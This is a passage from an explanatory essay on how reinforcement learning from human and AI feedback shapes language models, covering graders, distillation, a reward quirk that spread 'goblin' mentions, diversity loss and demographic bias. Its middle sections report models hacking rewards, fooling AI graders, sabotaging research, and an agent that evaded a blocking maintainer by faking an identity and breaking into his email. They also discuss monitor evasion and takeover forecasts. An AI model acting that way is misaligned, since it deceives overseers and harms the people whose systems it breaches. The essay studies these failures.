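The table shows percentage scores. AI judges grade the last two tests by comparing the model's answers with another model's.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Finished R1 |
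|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Stage 2, which used verifiable rewards, raised the mathematics score by 15 points but had little effect on general requests. Stage 4, which added preference rewards, improved results on general requests but had little effect on mathematics. The gains on general requests may be inflated, because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on judgments from an AI judge that used ArenaHard's prompt format. R1 may therefore have learned to produce answers that AI judges rate highly but that people don't necessarily prefer.

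### Human judgment behind an automatic reward

That reward model was trained on AI feedback, with no person choosing between answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged the answers and supplied 66,000 preference pairs. A separate reward model for safety was trained on 106,000 prompts whose answers were labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

DeepSeek also turned a human preference into a rule. The language reward in stage 2 was the share of words in the target language, so 1,000 words of reasoning that included 50 stray Chinese words would earn 0.95. This reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read.

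Human preferences may have influenced even R1-Zero. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data to the base model's training, but some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained its chat models on human comparisons, so DeepSeek's base model could have learned some of the resulting behavior before reinforcement learning began, though nobody has measured how much.

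DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, it relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

### Specialists merged into one model

Lambert (2026) said in a November talk at Cornell University, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, that post-training recipes had changed more in the past year than in the three years before that. Developers now often train many specialist models and merge them into one. Lambert traces the current method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, to MiMo-V2-Flash from the Chinese company Xiaomi. He lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use it.

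The specialists start from a shared model, and each goes through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its own field. The final model, called the student, then writes its own answers, and the specialist for that field, the teacher, supplies the probability it would have given each token. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

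where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. If the student gives a token a 40% chance and the teacher gives it 10%, the logarithm is 1.39 and training makes that token rarer. If the student gives 30% and the teacher 60%, the logarithm is −0.69 and the token becomes more common. The student therefore gets a signal at every token, on mistakes it actually makes.

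This last step involves no rater and no reward model, but it can still pass on human preferences. Suppose a teacher has reached the exact solution of the penalised objective from the first section, with reward $r$ and reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Substituting that solution for $\pi_T$ gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

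The final term does not depend on the student, so copying the teacher is the same optimisation as the RLHF that produced the teacher, with the same reward and penalty. If the reward for a writing specialist overvalued length, the student would learn to overvalue it too. The match is approximate in practice because real teachers do not reach the exact solution. Still, a developer could truthfully describe its last training stage as distillation even though human comparisons had shaped everything that stage transferred.

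Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The figures for the latest quarters are projections. Much of the computing goes to long tasks. In one day of a Microsoft training run, the median attempt at a software engineering problem took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Paying people to compare millions of such attempts would be too expensive, so developers use tests where they can and AI graders elsewhere.

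### Graders, rubrics and undisclosed data

Technical reports from 2025 describe several ways to combine these sources. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes using rules to score responses to checkable requests, an AI grader for requests with a reference answer, and, for the rest, ordinary RLHF with a reward model trained on human preference data.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had its Kimi K2 model compare its own answers using rubrics, some of which staff wrote for particular kinds of request. One rule targets a form of flattery by forbidding answers that open with a compliment to the user or the question. Moonshot also warned that its rubrics may favour confident-sounding answers even when the question is ambiguous. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes an AI grader with a separate rubric for each general prompt.

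In these systems, people do more of their work before training starts. They write rubrics, reference answers and difficult tasks, and their choices between finished answers make up a smaller part of the reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the other main use of human data today is for prompts and tasks at the limit of current models' ability. Comparisons are also expensive. The textbook puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000, with data delivered over perhaps six weeks, and much of the first batches may be unusable.

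The textbook also notes that, as of 2026, no developer had released an open model with all of its human preference data and an explanation of how the data were collected. The makers of Claude, GPT and Gemini disclose even less.

### Written specifications as grading criteria

In 2022, Constitutional AI gave an AI grader a short list of principles to apply. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is a long document that explains the company's reasons as well as its rules. Anthropic says that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings can replace human preference comparisons. People still decide what the constitution says, but a model interprets it for each pair of answers.

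OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. The model first learned from examples to recall OpenAI's safety policies and reason about them. During reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the relevant policy scored the model's answers. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from the grader to avoid rewarding reasoning for looking good.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance, arguing that more capable models need to use judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

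That argument makes sense for a model facing a new situation, but broad standards are harder to grade. Two graders will nearly always agree on whether an answer opens with a compliment, but they may well disagree on what care requires when a user asks for help hiding a drinking problem from his wife. The human raters of DeepMind's Sparrow were likewise more consistent about specific rules than about harm in general. The broader the written standard, the more the reward depends on what the grader learned earlier, which usually includes human preferences. Neither company has disclosed how much weight it gives this kind of grading relative to human comparisons.

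### What a grader inherits

Developers take precautions against the biases they expect in AI graders. Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of answers four times, shuffled the order of the answers, and averaged the results, in case the judge favoured a position. With random shuffling, about one pair in eight would still appear in the same order all four times. They also made sure that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset.

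Such corrections work for biases that a program can measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that wordiness and formatting habits are easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, which reflects human tendencies that labelling instructions often omit. It also lists prefix bias, in which the first words of an answer influence the choice too much.

A grader can strengthen a bias it learned from people. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over a candid one 56% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. A grader that predicts their choices well and always reports the likelier one will pick the flattering reply far more often. If it does so in 90% of pairs, a reward model trained on its verdicts will learn a gap of 2.2, about nine times as large. DeepSeek kept only pairs on which its grader's average scores differed by more than 1. This removes close calls,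 but it keeps any pair on which the grader's bias produces a large enough difference in scores.

How much bias reaches leading models this way is unknown. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained only a small model.

Models can also exploit AI graders. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models trained against AI graders learned hacks too subtle for the grader to notice, or fooled the grader by impersonating it.

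### The goblins

A small quirk in a reward can give a model a habit that millions of people notice. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

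Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

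OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. A reward unaffected by these words would have favoured them in about half. The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

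This was a reward for style. The case is good evidence of how a slightly skewed reward can affect a model. It is not evidence about human taste, because OpenAI has not shown that people preferred answers with goblins in them, and its account does not specify whether the reward came from raters' choices, written criteria or an AI grader.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes the further spread to its reuse of model outputs. Some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model started out mentioning goblins more often than the last. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons,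 while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. That fits OpenAI's explanation, but GPT-5.5 may also have trained on the faulty reward itself. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the two causes. As a stopgap, it instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction.

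A growing tendency to reassure people or to sound certain could spread the same way mentions of goblins did, but it would be harder to count because no single word would identify it.

### Good conduct in chat, bad conduct in agent tasks

The goblin references spread to conversations where nobody had rewarded them, but good behaviour does not always spread as readily. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat in programming tasks and then misbehaved more widely, for instance by sabotaging research. After RLHF on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps.

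The experiment shows that a developer could run its usual chat tests, get good results and still release an agent that misbehaves. It does not show how often normal training produces such an agent, because the researchers had first given the model information about ways to cheat. As with the simulated users who rewarded harmful advice, training can teach a model to behave differently in different situations, so approval in chat may not change what it does in a code repository. This case may differ from the goblins because the programming tasks had rewarded cheating, while nothing in other conversations had discouraged goblins.

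Mowshowitz reports in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that closing the loopholes helped, but removing examples of cheating from the training data did not. When cheating worked only half the time, the wider misbehaviour fell by roughly half. Anthropic also found that more varied RLHF prompts reduced this misbehaviour, which suggests that the problem lies partly in the narrow range of situations people had judged.

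Some observers see a similar split in released models. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of a model that chats and apologises does not seem to control the part that writes code. He compares the chatting part to a friendly ambassador whose government is planning an invasion without telling him. This is an opinion based on personal use of two models, and Anthropic's result does not depend on models having such parts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes misalignment mostly to how developers grade tasks that are hard to check, and argues that training a model's character has not compensated for this grading problem in practice.

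If a monitor catches one way of cheating and misses another, penalising every detected hack steers the model towards the one the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead confined what the model learned from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This also removed some hacks that the monitor could not detect, but they tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

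### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with a talk subtitled "What's working and what's not" (AI Safety Foundation, *AI alignment*, 2026). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, described RLHF as a temporary band-aid. They argued that training gives a model an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that more complex systems are learning to game the scoring.

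Christiano's example was a Claude agent in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a false identity to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email. The case does not show which part of the agent's training was responsible for this behavior.

Christiano then forecast the risk of an AI takeover, by which he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world and people cannot stop them. He put the chance within three years at about even if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). For the coming year, he put the risk nearer 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence at perhaps one in three if developers do not slow down (interview in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wants developers to stop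 improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Some parts of this argument are much better supported than others. There is evidence of optimisation exploiting flawed rewards in systems ranging from the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object to Cursor's coding model. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models exploit them in more sophisticated ways. The claim that gaming a grader could lead to seizing power is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist, and the probabilities are one expert's judgment. The case for the proposed pause rests mainly on the danger of theft, so a person could accept all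 of Christiano's claims about RLHF and reject the pause, or the reverse.

One reply is that developers have made mostly well-behaved models despite the scoring problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current language models pretty well aligned. He leaned towards trusting the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, though he thought it was a close call. But he wrote a year before the lecture, and he was still very worried about later models.

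Another reply comes from the researcher Alex Turner, who argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a reward strengthens whatever behaviour preceded it and need not make a model want reward. GPT-5.5's goblin habit fits this argument well, since the model was not obviously seeking anything. The argument is less reassuring about agents, because training that repeatedly strengthens cheating can produce a model that cheats regardless of what it wants.

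The most practical reply is that developers can repair the grading, as Anthropic did when it closed the loopholes in its programming tasks. Christiano accepts much of this. According to Patel's summary, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely agrees with him and remarks that, apart from the timing, he might have described much the same world in 2016.

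The dispute is therefore largely about whether grading can improve as fast as the models being graded. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the period of rapid progress he fears. People would then have to decide whether to trust that solution, and they might be no better at checking it than the evaluators who had ten minutes to test a program.

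## Loss of variety and whose preferences count, 2023–2026

A reward model usually gives an output the same score regardless of who asked for it. When people disagree about which of two outputs is better, the scores reflect which side is larger and by how much. Optimisation can then favour the majority's choice far out of proportion to its share of the votes.

Suppose raters compare two openings for a short story, one warm and one dry, and 60% choose the warm one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this split into a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. If the reference model writes both openings equally often, the exact solution of the penalised objective gives

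$$P(\text{warm}) = \frac{1.5^{1/\beta}}{1 + 1.5^{1/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the model writes the warm opening 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 69%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 98%.

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the split exactly, that training reaches the best possible policy, that only two openings exist, and that the prompt contains no clue about the reader's taste. Real training only approximates these conditions.

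A 60/40 split can also arise either because 60% of people always prefer the warm opening or because everyone is nearly indifferent and picks it six times out of ten. The reward gap is the same in both cases. The trained model's heavy use of the warm opening matters little if readers are nearly indifferent, but if tastes are fixed, 40% of readers almost always get the opening they would have rejected.

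Small majorities also compound across features. Suppose stories vary in ten unrelated ways, such as tone, length and type of ending, and people split 60/40 on each. If everyone's tastes are fixed, only 0.6% of people ($0.6^{10}$) prefer the majority option on all ten. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model writes a story with all ten majority features 84% of the time.

### Better summaries, less variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured how varied a model's outputs were before and after reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They set $\beta$ at 0.05, well below the values in the story example. The SFT and PPO versions each wrote 16 summaries per post for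 500 posts.

After PPO, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A measure of how often summaries contradict or imply one another hardly changed. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. That did not happen when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the change.

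PPO also had benefits. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, rated the PPO model above the SFT model both on Reddit posts and on news articles, a type of text neither model had been trained on. In a separate comparison of instruction-following models, the RLHF model's advantage was greatest on multi-step instructions unlike those in its training data.

The instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues suspect their measures missed one because they suit short outputs. The SFT model had also learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with human feedback, so the SFT model may have started out with some of the same narrowness.

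Raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ lowered both the quality and the variety of the summaries, although the formula predicts that variety should rise. The formula describes an ideal end point that PPO may not reach. The result suggests that a stronger KL penalty can't be relied on to preserve variety in text.

### A liking for familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that part of the narrowing comes from a bias that raters share. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar text and to find it more believable because it is easier to process. The researchers added this bias to the reward:

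$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, and a base model's probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ measures how typical the wording is. To estimate $\alpha$, they used 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. People tended to rate the more typical answer in each pair as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

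Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the base model tells the first twice as often as the second. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6, so the trained model tells the first joke $2^6 = 64$ times as often, and the second nearly disappears.

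The true size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, so some of the preference for typical wording may be a preference for clearer writing.

Their remedy is to ask for several answers at once, each with its probability, such as "five jokes about coffee with their probabilities". The model then gives a typical range of jokes, rather than the single most typical joke it tends to give when asked for one. The table shows an automatic diversity score averaged over several models, with people's diversity ratings, from 1 to 4, in brackets.

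| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

For jokes, simply asking for five brought most of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on the need for probabilities. When asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage if asked only to give all the answers and 87.2% if also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, scoring 93.8% with them and 92.4% without.

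### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether finished models repeat themselves and whether they resemble one another. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with a maximum score of 1.

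When 25 leading models each answered the same request several times, the average similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were often nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a sentence about phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

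The similarity scores exaggerate the problem, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In one of Jiang's tests, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, so the models do converge.

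The best-known example was the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original project's answers and found that 90% contained a river and 3% mentioned weaving. The rest used many other images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models.

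Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so a group of people might also choose that metaphor often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Preference training, SFT and shared data

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may be alike because they share sources of data or were trained on other models' outputs, but they did not try to establish the cause. DeepSeek, for example, found many answers by OpenAI's models in its web data. The models might also be alike because different companies' raters like the same things, but comparing finished models can't distinguish between these explanations.

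SFT also affects variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* tracked a series of models through controlled training and found that SFT and reward-based training affected variety differently. The effects also depended on whether the researchers measured the spread of next-token predictions or the variety of finished outputs. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that SFT can overfit to its examples and that the rigid format of chat prompts further restricts creativity.

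The summarization experiment by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence about preference training because they compared their PPO model with the SFT model it started from. It supports the claim that RLHF can make one model's answers to the same prompt more alike, but doesn't show that RLHF makes models from different companies alike.

### The same face and the same camera angle

For image generators, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the loss of variety as competition between kinds of picture. If $w_k$ is the share of pictures of kind $k$ and $\bar r_k$ is their average reward, then during training

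$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\,\big(\bar r_k - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of all the pictures. Kinds that score above average become more common, and with enough training only the highest-scoring kind survives. For two kinds with the reward gap of 0.405 from the story example, the ratio between their shares grows as $1.5^t$. After 10 units of training time, an even split has become 98 to 2, exactly as with $\beta = 0.1$. In this simplified model, training for longer without a KL penalty has the same effect as using a weaker penalty.

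The researchers added a bonus for unusual pictures. They grouped similar pictures for each prompt and gave each picture a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the number of pictures for the prompt and $n$ is the number in the picture's group. If 12 of 16 portraits face the camera and 4 are in profile, each camera-facing portrait gets a bonus of 1.15 and each profile gets 2. The researchers then multiplied the bonus by a weight and added it to the quality reward.

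They also changed when the model has to stay close to the original. In their measurements, the first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66% of the variety in the results. The usual KL penalty is weakest in those steps because it divides by the amount of noise, which is greatest at the start. They replaced it with a penalty that omits this division and applies only to the early steps.

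The table compares Flow-GRPO with their method. Diversity is a measure of how different the pictures look, and higher scores are better throughout.

| Generator and training reward | Diversity, Flow-GRPO | Diversity, DiverseGRPO | ImageReward, Flow-GRPO | ImageReward, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
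| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 1.30 | 1.32 |

Diversity increased by 14% to 19%, with no loss of measured quality. However, the researchers ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty because the penalty slowed improvement too much. The original Flow-GRPO experiments had shown that a KL penalty preserves diversity, so the gain over a model trained with the penalty may be smaller. The comparison also relied on automatic scores rather than people's judgments.

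The choice of reward model may matter as much as the bonus. Training the same generator with Flow-GRPO produced pictures that were 27% more diverse when the reward model was HPSv3, a newer preference model, than when it was PickScore. The HPSv3 pictures also scored lower on ImageReward, so part of the difference may come from weaker optimisation.

Other researchers report similar trade-offs, according to the survey by Liu, He and Li. DRIFT, which varies the prompts and reshapes the reward during training, increased diversity by 9–43% at the same level of alignment. D²-Align tries to remove a reward model's stylistic bias from its scores and comes with DivGenBench, a benchmark for this kind of collapse. DisCo penalises similar faces within a picture, which raised the share of unique faces from below 50% to 98.6%. The starting figure doesn't show that preference training caused the faces to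 look alike.

### Whose choices a model learns

A narrower range of answers matters more if it leaves out particular groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to about 1,500 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. It measured how far one set of answers would have to move along the response scale to match the other, so "strongly agree" is closer to "agree" than to "disagree".

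Base models' answers most closely matched the opinions of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Answers from OpenAI's models trained on human feedback moved closer to the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. This partly fits what OpenAI disclosed about the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and nearly all had degrees. But those raters judged answers to customers' requests rather than stating political opinions, and OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions. The study therefore does not establish whose influence caused the shift.

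The models also stopped reflecting the range of opinion within groups. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, assigned more than 99% probability to approval of President Joe Biden, while Americans were divided. A model can therefore badly misrepresent a group even when it chooses the group's most common answer.

Most preference datasets don't record who made each choice, so they can't be used to study such differences. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk, Bean and colleagues reviewed 95 papers and concluded that it was unclear how to collect feedback without bias, especially on subjective matters. Kirk and other colleagues then built PRISM, a dataset published in 2024 that links ratings to profiles of the people who gave them. It covers 1,500 participants born in 75 countries and about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers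 showed that judgments of the models depended on which participants they included. PRISM is in English, so it leaves out people who would use a chatbot only in another language.

Recruiting a wider range of raters is of limited use if the answers they compare all reflect the same values, because raters who hold other values have no way to express them. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports a survey of about 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. The researchers therefore had a model write deliberately different answers for people to compare.

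Several researchers have tested reward models directly:

- *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models' accuracy at predicting human preferences was about 4% lower on average for text in African American Language than for text in white mainstream English. They also often gave the African American version a lower score.
- *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Describing the intended group in the prompt was not enough to fix this.
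- *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traced gender and ethnic bias from visual preference data through reward models into video generators. Training on those rewards strengthened stereotyped portrayals and made them more consistent from frame to frame.

These are tests of research and open models, so they don't show how biased the reward models behind the leading products are.

Reward models also predict people's ratings less accurately where tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched the ratings less well for answers of similar quality and for answers that people disagreed about. This is partly a statistical effect, since almost any scorer does worse when the ratings it has to predict are close together. Still, if people like two answers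 equally and the reward model scores one higher, training favours that answer, though the difference in scores may not reflect anyone's taste.

### When less variety is an improvement

Variety is not always desirable. A model that always correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia is less varied than one that sometimes says Sydney. Most diversity measures count such mistakes as variety. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the PPO summaries were less varied but also better. They suggest using RLHF where a model will receive unfamiliar requests and considering SFT for uses such as writing many different stories.

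This defence works less well when a request has many good answers. A person who asks for a wedding toast may be delighted with it and never learn that thousands of others received almost the same one. The individual ratings used in training can't reflect this loss of variety, because each rater sees only a few outputs.

Changing the prompt can restore some of the lost variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, an increase that could be due to chance. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sampling across several languages brought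 out a wider range of cultural knowledge and values.

A company could build such methods into its product, so users wouldn't need to know about them. The methods also show that training had made many alternatives rare without removing them from the model. Prompting was less successful at representing opinions. When Santurkar and colleagues asked models to answer as members of a particular group, the answers usually matched that group's opinions a little better, but the models still represented some groups better than others.

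### A reward for each person or group

A more direct remedy is to stop averaging preferences across readers. If the reward model in the story example accounted for each reader's taste, nearly everyone could get the opening they preferred, even with a small $\beta$.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) grouped raters by their choices and trained a reward model for each group. It then trained one policy to do as well as possible for whichever group it served worst. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this raised the win rate for minority groups by more than 33% without harming the majority. The researchers constructed these groups for the experiment, so the groups' preferences were probably easier to separate than those of real users. The method also gives everyone the same compromise rather than tailoring answers to different people.

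Poddar and colleagues (2024) proposed variational preference learning, in which a model infers a short numerical description of a user's taste from a few of their comparisons. The reward then depends on this description as well as the prompt and answer. Researchers have also modelled the tastes of Pick-a-Pic's most active voters. Both projects are research demonstrations, and most people leave far fewer choices to learn from than those voters did.

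Demographic groups are an easier but cruder basis for personalisation. Suppose 65% of one group and 55% of another group of equal size prefer the warm opening, which gives 60% overall. With separate reward models and $\beta = 0.1$, the first group gets the warm opening 99.8% of the time and the second group gets it 88% of the time. The 45% of the second group who prefer the dry opening therefore see it only 12% of the time. Group rewards help most when the groups' majorities disagree, but they can reduce each person to a stereotype of the group. Jiang and colleagues therefore favour learning about individuals.

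Individual rewards bring back the problem of sycophancy. A person's ratings may reflect a preference for short answers, but they may also reflect a preference for having false beliefs confirmed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement, and Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to give harmful advice only to the users who rewarded such advice. It would be safer to personalise tone, length and visual style while keeping common standards for facts and safety. This boundary is hard to draw for moral and political questions, where people disagree about what counts as a fact or a harm.

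Separate rewards also don't guarantee separate behaviour when every user shares the same underlying model. For example, the reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality favoured mentions of goblins, which also appeared for users who had never chosen that personality.
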